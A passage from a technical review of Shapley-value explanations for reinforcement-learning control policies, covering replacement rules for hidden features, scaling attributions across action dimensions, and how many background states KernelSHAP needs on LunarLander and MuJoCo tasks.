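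Explanations based on impossible states can also be made deceptive. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but not on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked harmless.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement for reinforcement learning. They argue that a neural network usually makes some use of every input, so a guarantee of zero credit for unused features has little practical value. They also regard the policy's response to an invalid state as uninterpretable. However, their own road-sign example shows that conditional replacement can credit a feature the policy ignores. Each sign shows an arrow and a distance, and the vehicle ignores the distance. In the two states it visits, the arrow points right at 10 miles and left at 2 miles, so either feature is enough to predict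 the turn. Conditional replacement therefore gives each a credit of 0.25 for the turn.

Marginal and conditional replacement compute different quantities, so neither side of the dispute has found an error in the other's mathematics. Benchmark designers have to choose one as the target and score each explainer against the target it was designed for. In the example with $a=2x_1$, a perfect marginal explainer would be off by 1 on both features if the reference attribution were conditional, and that error would not measure how well the explainer works. For most control benchmarks, marginal replacement is the more practical main target because it needs only the policy and a log. Adding a conditional target on tasks with closely related features, such as Hopper or Ant, would show how much the conclusions depend on impossible states.

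### Estimating which states are plausible

Conditional replacement requires knowing which hidden values are likely given the visible ones. The most direct approach is to search the log for states with matching visible features, but continuous readings almost never repeat exactly. Suppose a match means that each visible feature falls within a band containing 10% of the logged states. If the features were independent, four visible features would leave about one match in a log of 10,000. Related features would leave more matches, but there would still be few or none when the coalition of visible features is large.

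The alternative is to fit a model of the states. Sarpong and Commey list Gaussian distributions, copulas (which model the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution) and generative neural networks. Any error in the fitted model carries over to the attributions, and evaluating more coalitions would not correct it. Let $a=2x_1$ again, but with the two features following a joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2=1$ is then $\rho$, and the conditional attributions in the state (1, 1) are $2-\rho$ and $\rho$. If the true correlation is 0.9 but the fitted model has 0.7, the unused feature $x_2$ receives 0.7 instead of 0.9.

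A third option skips the distribution of states and learns the average action directly. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Take a state that the agent visited and choose a random coalition.
2. Replace the hidden features with a value outside their normal range.
3. Train the second network to predict the policy's output from this partly hidden state, with squared error as the loss.

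Many states with different actions look the same once some features are hidden, so the second network learns their average action, which is what conditional replacement requires. A placeholder is valid here because this network, unlike the original policy, learns that the placeholder marks a hidden feature.

In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. Beechey and Şimşek also trained on versions with 24 to 36 features. Training converged, but exact values were infeasible to compute, so these runs show only that the method scales. Training on states from earlier in the agent's learning gave higher error than training on states from the final policy, even after they reweighted the data. A benchmark should therefore log fresh episodes from the frozen agent rather than reuse its training data.

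All of these games have discrete states, whereas MuJoCo tasks and LunarLander have continuous ones. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to adapt easily to continuous actions, but they call continuous states a key challenge because stored experience covers them thinly.

### Causal replacement on a robotic lever

Some relations between features run in only one direction. A lander high above the pad cannot have a leg on the ground, but a lander with no leg on the ground can be at almost any height. *RelShap* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which $x_1$ determines $x_2$ but not the reverse. When only $x_1$ is visible, the explainer fills in the matching $x_2$, but when only $x_2$ is visible, it draws $x_1$ as marginal replacement would. This moves half of the marginal attribution of $x_2$ to $x_1$. For the policy $2x_1+x_2$ with means of 0.9 and 0, this would change the attributions from 0.2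 and 1 to 0.7 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking again.

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, generalise this idea. The researcher specifies which features influence which others. Making a feature visible then means setting it by intervention, which can change features further down the causal order but not those further up. In the example with $a=2x_1$ and two identical features, the attributions are (2, 0) if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and (1, 1) if $x_2$ causes $x_1$.

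Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared this method with KernelSHAP on a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The agent observed eight features: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four action dimensions moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper. The agent learned in two simulators, then ran 15 episodes on the real robot. From two of these episodes, they chose three moments when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever, and they used the other 13 episodes as the background set. Their causal order placed the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper gap and the two distances, and the lever's current angle last.

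Under both causal Shapley values and KernelSHAP, the gripper gap mattered least for moving the joints while the arm pushed the lever, and the two methods' attributions for the target angle were similar throughout. They differed mainly on the arm's position, where causal Shapley values generally gave more credit to the joint angles and KernelSHAP gave more to the two distances between gripper and lever. While the arm pulled, those distances accounted for over half of KernelSHAP's total attribution in three of the four action dimensions.

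Remman and colleagues concluded that causal information can bring explanations closer to human intuition, and they kept that conclusion in the peer-reviewed version of 2022. They argued that the joint angles should rank high because the agent controls the joints directly. That ranking is weak support for the causal method because it follows largely from the causal order they supplied. The order places the joint angles before the distances, and the method passes credit back to earlier variables. A policy could also rely mainly on the distances, in which case KernelSHAP's ranking would have correctly reflected what the network uses.

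At the grasping moment, the causal method gave the lever's current angle the least credit of any feature, although a robot presumably needs the lever's position to grasp it. Remman and colleagues called this curious and suggested that the causal method had passed some of the credit to features earlier in the order. Their software also required them to include influences they did not believe existed, such as an effect of the joint angles on the gripper gap. The study shows that the replacement rule changes the explanation of a real controller, but with one agent, three moments and no numerical test of faithfulness, it does not show which rule is better.

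### Reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey's survey, from July 2026, sorts attribution methods by five choices: what a hidden feature means, what the input is compared with, which path the method follows between the two, how it perturbs inputs, and what quantity it passes backwards through a network. They turn these choices into a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Applied to KernelSHAP on the lander, it could look like this:

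| Item | What to report | On the lander |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and explained output | The frozen policy; the main-engine command; single states or an average |
| R2 | Features and processing | Eight raw features; signed or absolute attributions; any rescaling |
| R3 | Reference values | Number of background states, their episodes, and how the researcher selected them |
| R4 | Meaning of a hidden feature | Marginal replacement, with hidden values taken together from one state |
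| R5 | Path or coalitions | All 256 coalitions, or the number sampled |
| R6 | Mathematical guarantees | Attributions sum to the action minus the average action |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Random seeds and variation between repeated runs |
| R8 | Sanity check | Whether attributions change when the network's weights are randomised |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, with the replacement values it uses |
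| R10 | Known failure modes | Height and leg contact are related, so some composite states are impossible |

R3 and R4 are easy to confuse. Two studies can use the same 1,000 background states and still compute different quantities, because one ignores the visible features when choosing replacement values and the other chooses values from states that match them. When features are related, listing only the background set therefore doesn't define the attributions.

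The survey also gives three checks to run in order when two explainers disagree. The researcher first confirms that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then compares their replacement rules and reference values, and then measures each explainer's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. A difference counts as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after all three checks.

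## How can attributions be compared across action dimensions?

Each action dimension is a separate output of the policy with its own attributions, so a feature can matter for one joint and hardly at all for another. On Swimmer, Engelhardt and colleagues found that the front tip's speed along the y-axis affected the first rotor's torque a lot and the second's very little. The angle of the second rotor showed the opposite pattern.

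Some tests still require a single number per feature. Blinding, for example, removes a feature from the input for every joint at once, so it produces only one change in the agent's return. A researcher can't compare that change with six or eight attributions, one for each joint.

Averaging a feature's attributions over the action dimensions gives a single number, but actions that vary more count for more. In every state, the attributions for an action sum to the difference between that action and its average. If one joint's commands all deviated ten times as far from their average, every attribution for that joint would be ten times as large. In the six benchmark tasks, every command is limited to the range −1 to 1, so the differences in variation come from how much of that range the agent uses for each action.

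### Dividing by the standard deviation

To correct for this, Engelhardt and colleagues average the absolute attribution over states, divide by the standard deviation of the action, and then average over the action dimensions:

$$I_{j,i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi^{(n)}_{j,i}\bigr|,\qquad I_j=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{I_{j,i}}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\phi^{(n)}_{j,i}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for action dimension $i$ in state $n$, $N$ is the number of states, $D$ is the number of action dimensions, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of action dimension $i$. They use the same scaling in their measure of estimation error.

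The scaling can reverse a ranking. Consider a made-up robot with a hip and an ankle. Its hip command varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and its ankle command hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two of the policy's features have the following importances (average absolute attributions):

| Feature | Importance for hip | Importance for ankle | Unscaled average | Scaled average |
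|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.205 | (0.40/0.8 + 0.01/0.05)/2 = 0.35 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | (0.10/0.8 + 0.04/0.05)/2 = 0.4625 |

Feature A has almost three times the unscaled importance of B, but B ranks higher after scaling because it accounts for much of the ankle's small variation. Both rankings are valid, but they differ in how much a change in the ankle command counts relative to an equal change in the hip command. B outranks A only if the ankle's weight is more than ten times the hip's. The ratio is 1 with unscaled averaging and 0.8/0.05 = 16 after dividing by the standard deviations.

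The main advantage of dividing a command's attributions by its standard deviation is that the units cancel. Converting the command into newton-metres multiplies both by the same factor, so the scaled importance stays the same. For the same reason, the scaled importance doesn't reflect how strong the motor is.

### Dependence on the agent and the states

The standard deviation of an action depends on the agent's behaviour, so two agents on the same task can have different scales. Suppose a feature has an importance of 0.4 for a joint whose command has a standard deviation of 0.8, and both numbers are half as large for a gentler agent. Dividing importance by standard deviation gives 0.5 for both agents, although the feature moves the first agent's joint twice as far. This scaling is reasonable for comparing what share of each agent's usual variation the feature explains, but it hides the difference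 in how strongly the agents react.

The choice of states matters in the same way. In the example, the ranking flips back if the ankle's standard deviation rises above 0.08 and the importances stay the same. This could happen if a researcher computes the attributions on one set of states and the standard deviations on another that includes a few stumbles. In HalfCheetah, a joint's command may vary a lot over a full stride but be almost constant within one phase of it. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each phase would make the joint look more important in the phases where its command varies least. A benchmark should therefore compute the standard deviations once, on a stated set of states, and use them for every phase and every explainer.

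### Actions that hardly vary

Each action must lie between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to zero. The weight $1/\sigma_i$ is therefore at least 1 and has no upper limit, so a joint that the agent barely uses can dominate the average.

With marginal replacement, a joint's attributions don't necessarily shrink along with the standard deviation of its command. Suppose a command equals $x_1-x_2$, and the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.995. They nearly cancel in the states the agent visits, so the command's standard deviation is only 0.1. Marginal replacement removes this correlation, and each feature receives an average absolute attribution of about 0.8 if the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Dividing by 0.1 gives a scaled importance of about 8, compared with about 0.8 for a feature that alone sets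 another command.

Scaling also magnifies estimation errors. If a feature has no effect on the ankle but the explainer's estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average absolute attribution is about 0.008, because absolute errors don't cancel. Dividing by 0.05 turns this into 0.16, almost as much as feature A's real contribution to the ankle (0.2).

Software for training robot policies has a similar problem when it rescales data. According to a comment in the code of OpenTau, one such library, dividing by the near-zero standard deviation of a constant dimension can inflate values to about 100 million. The code replaces any standard deviation below $10^{-8}$ with 1. This prevents division by zero, but a joint with a standard deviation of 0.001 would still get a weight of 1,000. For attributions, it is safer to set a much higher minimum before looking at the results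 and to report the joints below it separately.

### Other scales and weights

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses | Result for features A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Importance relative to the agent's usual variation | Size of the command; physical effect | B first |
| Fixed action limits | Size of the command as a fraction of its range; comparisons between agents | Importance for actions that use little of their range | A first |
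| Separate reports | Which feature matters for which action | A single ranking | A first for hip, B first for ankle |
| Percentage shares | Relative importance within each action | How much the action varies | Tie |
| Effect on movement or return | Physical consequences | Independence from the simulator and the chosen outcome | A first unless the ankle's weight is over ten times the hip's |

**Fixed limits.** *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard formula for rescaling an action $a$ with lower limit $L$ and upper limit $H$:

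$$\hat a=2\,\frac{\operatorname{clip}(a,L,H)-L}{H-L}-1,$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the limits to the nearest limit. The scale does not change when the agent or the sampled states change. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses a scale of this kind for an agent that controls industrial air compressors. Its outputs are compressor setpoints divided by their maximum allowable value. In one configuration the air pressure had an attribution of 0.374, meaning that it raised the normalised output by 0.374 compared with the reference input. The paper cautions against reading such values as statements about the system's absolute behaviour.

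Scaling by fixed action limits doesn't help to compare joints in the benchmark tasks, because every command already runs from −1 to 1. The formula leaves permitted actions unchanged, so the result is the unscaled average. If the network's raw output goes beyond the limits, the explainer should be applied to the clipped action, because a feature that raises the output from 1 to 3 has no effect on the robot.

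Reporting attributions separately for each action dimension avoids having to choose weights for combining them. Yasui and colleagues did this for HalfCheetah, using a grid of 17 features by 6 joints for each running phase. The grids show links that an average over joints would hide. As the robot lands on its front leg, the angle of the front thigh becomes more important, mainly for controlling the front foot. When the robot leans back before a jump, the body's pitching speed mainly affects the front shin.

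The drawback is the volume of numbers, 1,020 for ten phases. The colours are also easy to misread because Yasui and colleagues scaled each grid by its own smallest and largest values, so the strongest cell has the same colour in every phase, whatever its actual value. Within a grid, joints can still stand out simply because their commands vary more.

Converting importances to percentage shares, by dividing each one by the total for its action, makes every action count equally. If A and B were the only features counted, A would have 80% of the hip's total and 20% of the ankle's, and B would have the rest, so both would average 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation does not equalise the totals. In the example, the scaled importances of A and B sum to 0.625 for the hip and 1.0 for the ankle.

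Shares have no units and avoid the very large weights that small standard deviations produce. But they give a joint that barely moves as much weight as one that drives the robot, even if the first joint's attributions are mostly estimation error. Shares also depend on which features the observation includes. For example, adding contact forces to Ant's observation can lower a leg angle's share without changing its attribution.

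**Effect on movement.** Equal commands can have unequal physical effects. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), a paper on optimising robot actions, describes how the HalfCheetah model multiplies each command by a gear ratio to produce a torque. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) lists the ratios for a similar cheetah in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of tasks. They range from 120 newton-metres per unit of command at the back thigh to 30 at the front foot. An attribution of 0.1 therefore represents 12 newton-metres at the thigh and 3 at the foot. In the hip-and-ankle example, feature A would stay ahead of B even with a fourfold difference like this.

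Torque is still not movement. A foot in the air can swing without pushing the robot forward. A researcher could measure the effect directly by changing one command slightly in the simulator and recording the change in forward speed. If $w_i(s)$ is the change in speed per unit of command $i$ in state $s$, then

$$\sum_i w_i(s)\,\phi_{j,i}(s)$$

is feature $j$'s attribution for the weighted sum of the commands, because Shapley values are linear in the payoff. This sum keeps the signs. If a feature raises the speed through the hip and lowers it by the same amount through the ankle, its net attribution is zero. Every method that averages absolute attributions would count both contributions as positive.

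On the lander, commands can vary without any physical effect. An agent could swing the side-booster command between −0.4 and 0.4 throughout the descent without firing a booster, because that range is inside the dead zone. Dividing by the standard deviation would still give these swings full weight. Explaining engine power instead of the command avoids this problem. In the earlier two-feature example, the main engine fires only when both height and vertical speed are visible, and then at 65% power, so each feature receives 0.325.

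The outcome game of Beechey and colleagues needs no scaling, because a coalition determines the whole action and the payoff is a single expected return. Weighting each action dimension by how much the return changes when the researcher disturbs it takes less computation and still explains behaviour, but the weights may hold only for small disturbances. For example, in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, performance declined gradually as the cheetah robot's motors lost up to 30% of their strength, but at 40% the robot could no longer move meaningfully.

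Return-based weights also make later tests of return partly circular. If a benchmark uses the return to calculate importance and then checks whether important features affect the return, part of the agreement comes from using the return in both steps.

Most benchmarks should report attributions for each action dimension separately as their main result. When a test needs one number per feature, the scaled average is a reasonable choice if researchers also report the standard deviations and the unscaled average. If the two averages rank the features differently, researchers should state that the ranking depends on the weights.

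### Discrete action numbers

None of these scales works for the action numbers in the discrete version of LunarLander, which are only labels: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If an agent does nothing in half of the background states and fires the main engine in the other half, KernelSHAP computes an average action of 1, which is the label for the left engine.

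Attributions of the label also depend on the numbering. Suppose an agent fires the main engine when it can observe its vertical speed. Without that feature, it does nothing half the time and fires the right engine otherwise. Observing vertical speed raises the average label from 1.5 to 2, so the feature receives +0.5. If the designers had numbered the main engine 1 and the left engine 2, the average label would fall from 1.5 to 1 and the attribution would be −0.5, even though the agent's behavior is the same. Dividing by the standard deviation would not correct the sign.

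Qian and colleagues warn that predicting these labels with a single continuous output is ill-posed, even though it can give the right answer in individual states. In one of their examples, a linear regression that imitated the PPO agent produced 2.02, which rounds to the label for the main engine. The speed of descent contributed most to this choice, which seems sensible. But when used for whole episodes, the same approach crashed the lander, and the regressions that imitated the A2C and DQN agents earned −598.8% and −1,471.0% of those agents' returns.

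Another of their examples shows how the error arises. In one state, their logistic regression gave probabilities of 0.03 for doing nothing, 0.38 for the left engine, 0.28 for the main engine and 0.31 for the right engine. The left engine is the most likely action, but the average label is about 1.9, which rounds to 2, the label for the main engine. The main engine is the least likely of the three engines.

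Beechey and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the policy game for discrete actions by explaining the probability of each action. In the vertical-speed example, the probability of firing the main engine rises from 0 to 1, so the attribution is 1 under either numbering. This gives four sets of attributions for the lander, one per action. Because the four probabilities always sum to 1, a feature that makes one action more likely must make others less likely, and its four attributions sum to zero. Averaging the signed attributions would therefore give zero for every feature. A benchmark should report the four sets separately, or explain only the probability of the action that the agent chose.

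## What does it prove when an explainer agrees with a larger run of itself?

If an explainer's attributions barely change when it uses more background states, adding more probably wastes computing time. The attributions may still be wrong, because a larger run repeats every mistake that doesn't depend on the number of states. Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in their first experiment to test how many background states KernelSHAP needs on the lander and five MuJoCo robots.

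### The 2024 background-size experiment

The experiment had five steps:

1. Run the agent for 10 episodes and store every state it visits.
2. Reduce this log to a background set of $N$ states, where $N$ is 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One version samples the states at random. The other uses k-means clustering, which sorts the log into $N$ groups of similar states and keeps the centre of each group.
3. Use KernelSHAP with this background set to explain 1,000 states from other episodes.
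4. Explain the same 1,000 states with 1,000 background states, and treat the result as the reference attribution.
5. Divide each action dimension's attributions by the standard deviation of that action, then compute the root-mean-square difference between the two runs.

Engelhardt and colleagues repeated each run five times. On every task the difference, which they called the error, fell in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, so they fitted a power law to it. The last two columns below show values from their fitted curves for sets of 5 and 100 states.

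| Task | Fitted error, sampling | Fitted error, clustering | Sampling, $N$ = 5 and 100 | Clustering, $N$ = 5 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | $0.53\,N^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N^{-0.83}$ | 0.23 and 0.046 | 0.14 and 0.012 |
| Swimmer | $0.38\,N^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N^{-0.97}$ | 0.14 and 0.024 | 0.048 and 0.003 |
| Hopper | $0.50\,N^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N^{-0.71}$ | 0.22 and 0.048 | 0.12 and 0.014 |
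| Walker2d | $0.42\,N^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N^{-0.64}$ | 0.20 and 0.048 | 0.13 and 0.019 |
| HalfCheetah | $0.23\,N^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N^{-0.57}$ | 0.10 and 0.024 | 0.060 and 0.011 |
| Ant | $0.23\,N^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N^{-0.43}$ | 0.11 and 0.030 | 0.060 and 0.017 |

An error of 0.05 means that attributions typically differ from the reference by 5% of the command's usual variation.

Engelhardt and colleagues considered a background set large enough if its error was well below the standard deviation of the attributions themselves, measured on the same scale. They concluded that five states were enough on all six tasks. In plots of Swimmer's attributions, only the results from a single background state looked clearly different. The researchers were surprised that so few states were enough, because filling in many hidden features means averaging over a space with many dimensions.

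The line is a lenient standard, because an error that reached it would be as large as the variation the attributions are meant to describe. The line also pools all features, so its height depends mostly on those with large attributions. On HalfCheetah, the features' average absolute attributions range from near 0 to about 0.25 on this scale, and the error with five sampled states is 0.10. That is accurate enough to tell a strong feature from a weak one in a given state, but often not to tell two weak ones apart.

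Explaining the 1,000 states took minutes on the lander and hours on the larger robots. On Ant, the time rose from about 2 hours with the smallest background set to about 6 with the largest. Clustering added tens of seconds at most, and random sampling took less than a hundredth of a second. Engelhardt and colleagues recommended clustering because it gave smaller errors for almost no extra time.

### Why the sampling error falls as 1/√N

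*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that under marginal replacement, the attributions for a background set are the average of the attributions for each of its states alone. For the two-feature lander policy from earlier, a background state at height 0.8 and vertical speed −0.5 gives attributions of 0.45 for height and 0.25 for vertical speed. A background state at height 0.4 and vertical speed −0.8 gives 0.18 and 0.14. A background set made up of these two states gives the averages, 0.315 and 0.195.

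Choosing background states at random is therefore like estimating an average from a random sample. If the attributions for single background states have variance $\tau^2$, the average over $N$ of them has variance $\tau^2/N$, and its typical error is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt N}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many states. The fitted exponents for sampling, from 0.44 to 0.60, are all close to the predicted 0.5.

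The formula determines how quickly the error falls, but the size of the error depends on $\tau$. Merrick and Taly give an example where 100 background states were too few. Their model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, and they asked how much the time of day contributed. With 100 states chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even the sign of the contribution was unclear. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. The time of day had the largest attribution of any feature against more than 60% of the individual background states, but its positive and negative values nearly cancelled in the average. By the same formula, five states would leave a margin of about 114 rentals on either side.

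### Why clustering did better on most tasks

A random sample can include several near-copies of one situation and miss another. Cluster centres are spread across the whole log, and Engelhardt and colleagues attribute the smaller errors to this better coverage.

Weighting the centres can help further. SHAP, the library that implements KernelSHAP, includes a clustering function for background sets. The interpret-community *gpu_kmeans module* page describes a version that weights each centre by the number of states it represents and rounds its features to values that occur in the data. Apart from the rounding, the weighted average of the centres equals the average of the logged states. For a linear policy, marginal attributions depend only on that average, so a single centre would give the correct values.

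For a nonlinear policy, the error depends on how nonlinear the policy is within each cluster. In the earlier example, where the command equals the size of the lander's tilt, using a single cluster puts the centre at the mean tilt of zero, and the tilt gets an attribution of 0.5 instead of 0. Two centres, at 0.5 and −0.5, reproduce the log exactly and remove the error.

Clusters are harder to keep small when states can differ in more ways. The fitted clustering exponents are consistent with this explanation, falling steadily from 0.97 and 0.83 on the two tasks with 8 features to 0.43 on Ant, which has 27. On Swimmer, the fitted sampling error is 1.7 times the clustering error at $N=1$ and 9 times at $N=100$. On Ant, the two exponents are nearly equal, so clustering roughly halves the error at every $N$. Clustering is still useful there, since 20 cluster centres do about as well as 80 sampled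 states.

Later work found no such advantage on other data. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of choosing background sets on about 50 datasets, mostly tables and images. Clustering with k-medoids did not consistently represent the data better than random sampling and often led to higher errors. K-medoids represents each cluster by one of its members. If each of these members counts equally, rare situations get too much weight, which may explain part of the disagreement.

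Baniecki and colleagues recommend kernel thinning instead, an algorithm that picks a subset whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full dataset. On four tabular tasks, it reduced KernelSHAP's error by 38% to 40% compared with random samples of the same size, and it took less than 0.1 seconds to reduce 1,000 points to 32. A control benchmark could easily add it as a third option.

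### Errors that both runs share

Write the explainer's output with $N$ background states as

$$\hat\phi_N=\phi^*+b+e_N,$$

where $\phi^*$ is the attribution the researcher wants, $b$ is an error that does not depend on the background set's size, and $e_N$ is the error from using only $N$ states. Subtracting the reference run gives

$$\hat\phi_N-\hat\phi_{1000}=e_N-e_{1000}.$$

The shared error $b$ cancels when the two runs are compared, however large it is. An explainer that mixed up the lander's height and vertical speed would still produce a smooth curve that falls as $1/\sqrt N$, and one that returned zero for every feature would get a perfect score at every $N$.

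In the 2024 experiment both runs used the same method, replacement rule, agent and log, and each of these can hide an error.

Agreement with a larger run does not show that the replacement rule is the right one. In the earlier example with two identical features, small and large KernelSHAP runs would both converge to the marginal attributions of 2 and 0, even if the researcher wants the conditional values of 1 and 1.

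According to the SHAP documentation, KernelSHAP by default evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. When this number exceeds the number of possible coalitions, KernelSHAP evaluates them all, as *RelShap* notes. With these defaults, the lander, Swimmer and Hopper have no error from missing coalitions, but Ant's 2,102 coalitions are about 0.0016% of the total. If two Ant runs use the same coalitions, much of the resulting error cancels when they are compared. Otherwise, the gap between them includes noise that extra background states can't remove. That noise would flatten the error curve, which may be one reason for Ant's low exponents.

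The software can also introduce an error that both runs share, by dropping features. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP has by default selected only ten features for each KernelSHAP explanation. At least 17 of Ant's 27 features would receive an attribution of zero in each state, and two runs could easily agree on zero for a feature that the policy uses. The previous default also selected features when KernelSHAP had evaluated less than 20% of the coalitions, as is the case for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

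Both background sets came from the same 10 logged episodes, so comparing them can't show whether those episodes are typical of the agent. Suppose differences between episodes account for 10% of the variance $\tau^2$. Using 10 episodes then leaves a squared error of $0.1\,\tau^2/10=0.01\,\tau^2$, which is as large as the error from using only 100 states. Drawing more states from the same episodes doesn't reduce this error, but taking the reference from a fresh set of episodes would reveal it.

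**The agent.** A retrained agent can have a different $\tau$ and need a different number of background states, even on the same task.

Calling the difference between the two runs "error" can also mislead, because each background distribution defines its own target Shapley values, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes. On the lander, KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition, so the run with five background states computes exact Shapley values for that background, and the reference run does the same for its 1,000 states. The difference therefore shows how sensitive the attributions are to the choice of background states, but it is little evidence of KernelSHAP's accuracy.

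Using the full dataset as the reference would remove $e_{1000}$ but not $b$. Baniecki and colleagues ran each explainer on all the validation data or, for large datasets, on 20 times as many points as in the compressed set. They averaged three runs for random explainers, and they put "ground truth" in quotation marks when describing the reference. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* similarly cautions that its full-data reference need not be an exact Shapley computation, because it uses the same limited number of coalitions as the smaller runs.

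### The effect of a noisy reference

The reference run also has sampling error, because its 1,000 states are only a sample of the log. This tends to make the measured error too low if the reference contains the smaller set, and too high if the two sets are drawn separately.

If the researcher draws the two sets independently from a large log, their variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_N-\hat\phi_{1000})^2\bigr]=\tau^2\left(\frac1N+\frac1{1000}\right).$$

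If instead the small set is part of the reference set, the reference is a weighted average of the small set's attribution and that of the other $1000-N$ states:

$$\hat\phi_{1000}=\frac{N}{1000}\,\hat\phi_N+\left(1-\frac{N}{1000}\right)\hat\phi_{\text{rest}}.$$

The gap is then $(1-N/1000)(\hat\phi_N-\hat\phi_{\text{rest}})$. The two terms in the second bracket have variances $\tau^2/N$ and $\tau^2/(1000-N)$, so the expected squared gap is

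$$\left(1-\frac{N}{1000}\right)^2\tau^2\left(\frac1N+\frac1{1000-N}\right)=\tau^2\left(\frac1N-\frac1{1000}\right).$$

Compared with the true sampling error $\tau/\sqrt N$, the measured error is off by the following amounts:

| Background states | Independent samples | Small set inside the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% too high | 0.5% too low |
| 100 | 5% too high | 5% too low |
| 500 | 22% too high | 29% too low |
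| 1,000 | 41% too high | 100% too low |

Engelhardt and colleagues do not report which case applies. Nested sets can easily arise by accident, because SHAP's sampling function draws states without replacement and uses the same random seed by default. It relies on scikit-learn's *sklearn.utils.resample*, which, according to its documentation page, shuffles the data and takes a slice. With the same seed and log, the 100-state set is therefore the first 100 states of the 1,000-state set.

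Up to $N=100$, the distortion would change a fitted exponent by only about 0.01, so it cannot explain why Swimmer's sampling exponent is 0.60 rather than 0.50. But it would matter in an experiment that compared 500 states with a reference of 1,000.

The lander is a special case because its whole log contains only about 1,700 states. A reference of 1,000 covers 59% of them, so even a separately drawn set of 100 would share about 59 states with it. For two separate draws without replacement, the expected squared gap is

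$$\tau^2\left(\frac1N+\frac1{1000}-\frac2{1700}\right).$$

The last two terms almost cancel, so at $N=100$ the measured error is within 1% of $\tau/\sqrt N$. This accuracy is a little misleading, because the reference is close only to the answer for this log, which contains at most ten landings.

It is also unclear whether the reference for the clustered sets consisted of sampled states or cluster centres, though Swimmer's results suggest cluster centres. Its sampling curve implies that $\tau$ is about 0.24, so a reference of 1,000 sampled states would have its own error of about $0.24/\sqrt{1000}=0.008$. The fitted gap for 100 cluster centres is only 0.003. Unless the fit is poor at that point, the centres were closer to the reference than a randomly sampled reference would be to the full log's values. If Engelhardt and colleagues used a different reference for each selection method, the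 size of clustering's advantage is uncertain. Scoring both methods against the whole log would resolve this, but would take a lot of computing for the MuJoCo tasks.

### Setting a computing budget

The experiment is still a sound convergence test, and Engelhardt and colleagues described their reference as only approximately true. They wanted to know how the size and selection of the background set affect the attributions. Keeping the method, agent and log the same in both runs is the right way to isolate that effect.

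*MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for models of data that vary over space and time, evaluates all its methods on the same coalitions, so differences between methods with the same features can't come from the choice of coalitions. It scores the methods against a reference that draws hidden values from their exact conditional distribution, so it can detect errors in the rule for replacing those values.

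The fitted curves can be used to choose a background size. To bring the error down to 0.05, the lander needs about 86 sampled states or 18 cluster centres, and Ant needs about 32 or 8. Explaining 1,000 lander states using all 254 coalitions that leave some features visible and some hidden takes about 22 million policy evaluations with 86 background states and 4.6 million with 18.

Computing time does not always rise in proportion to the number of background states. On Ant, a thousandfold increase only about tripled the time, presumably because much of the work is the same for any background size. A small set is therefore sensible while developing a benchmark, but a larger one may be worth a few more hours for the final results.

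A researcher can also estimate the sampling error without a large reference run. Merrick and Taly compute the attributions separately for each background state and use their spread to form a 95% confidence interval:

$$\bar\phi\pm\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution and $s$ is the standard deviation across the background states. Each feature gets its own interval, so a strong feature can't hide the uncertainty of a weak one. The method requires random background states, so it does not apply to cluster centres, and it misses the same shared errors as a larger run would.

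### Why a 2022 study recommended larger sets

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, advised researchers to use as large a background set as possible, and even to consider the whole training set. They trained a small neural network on 70% of 44,918 intensive-care admissions to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They explained its predictions for the other 30% with DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for deep networks. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random background sets and compared the results with each other rather than with a single reference.

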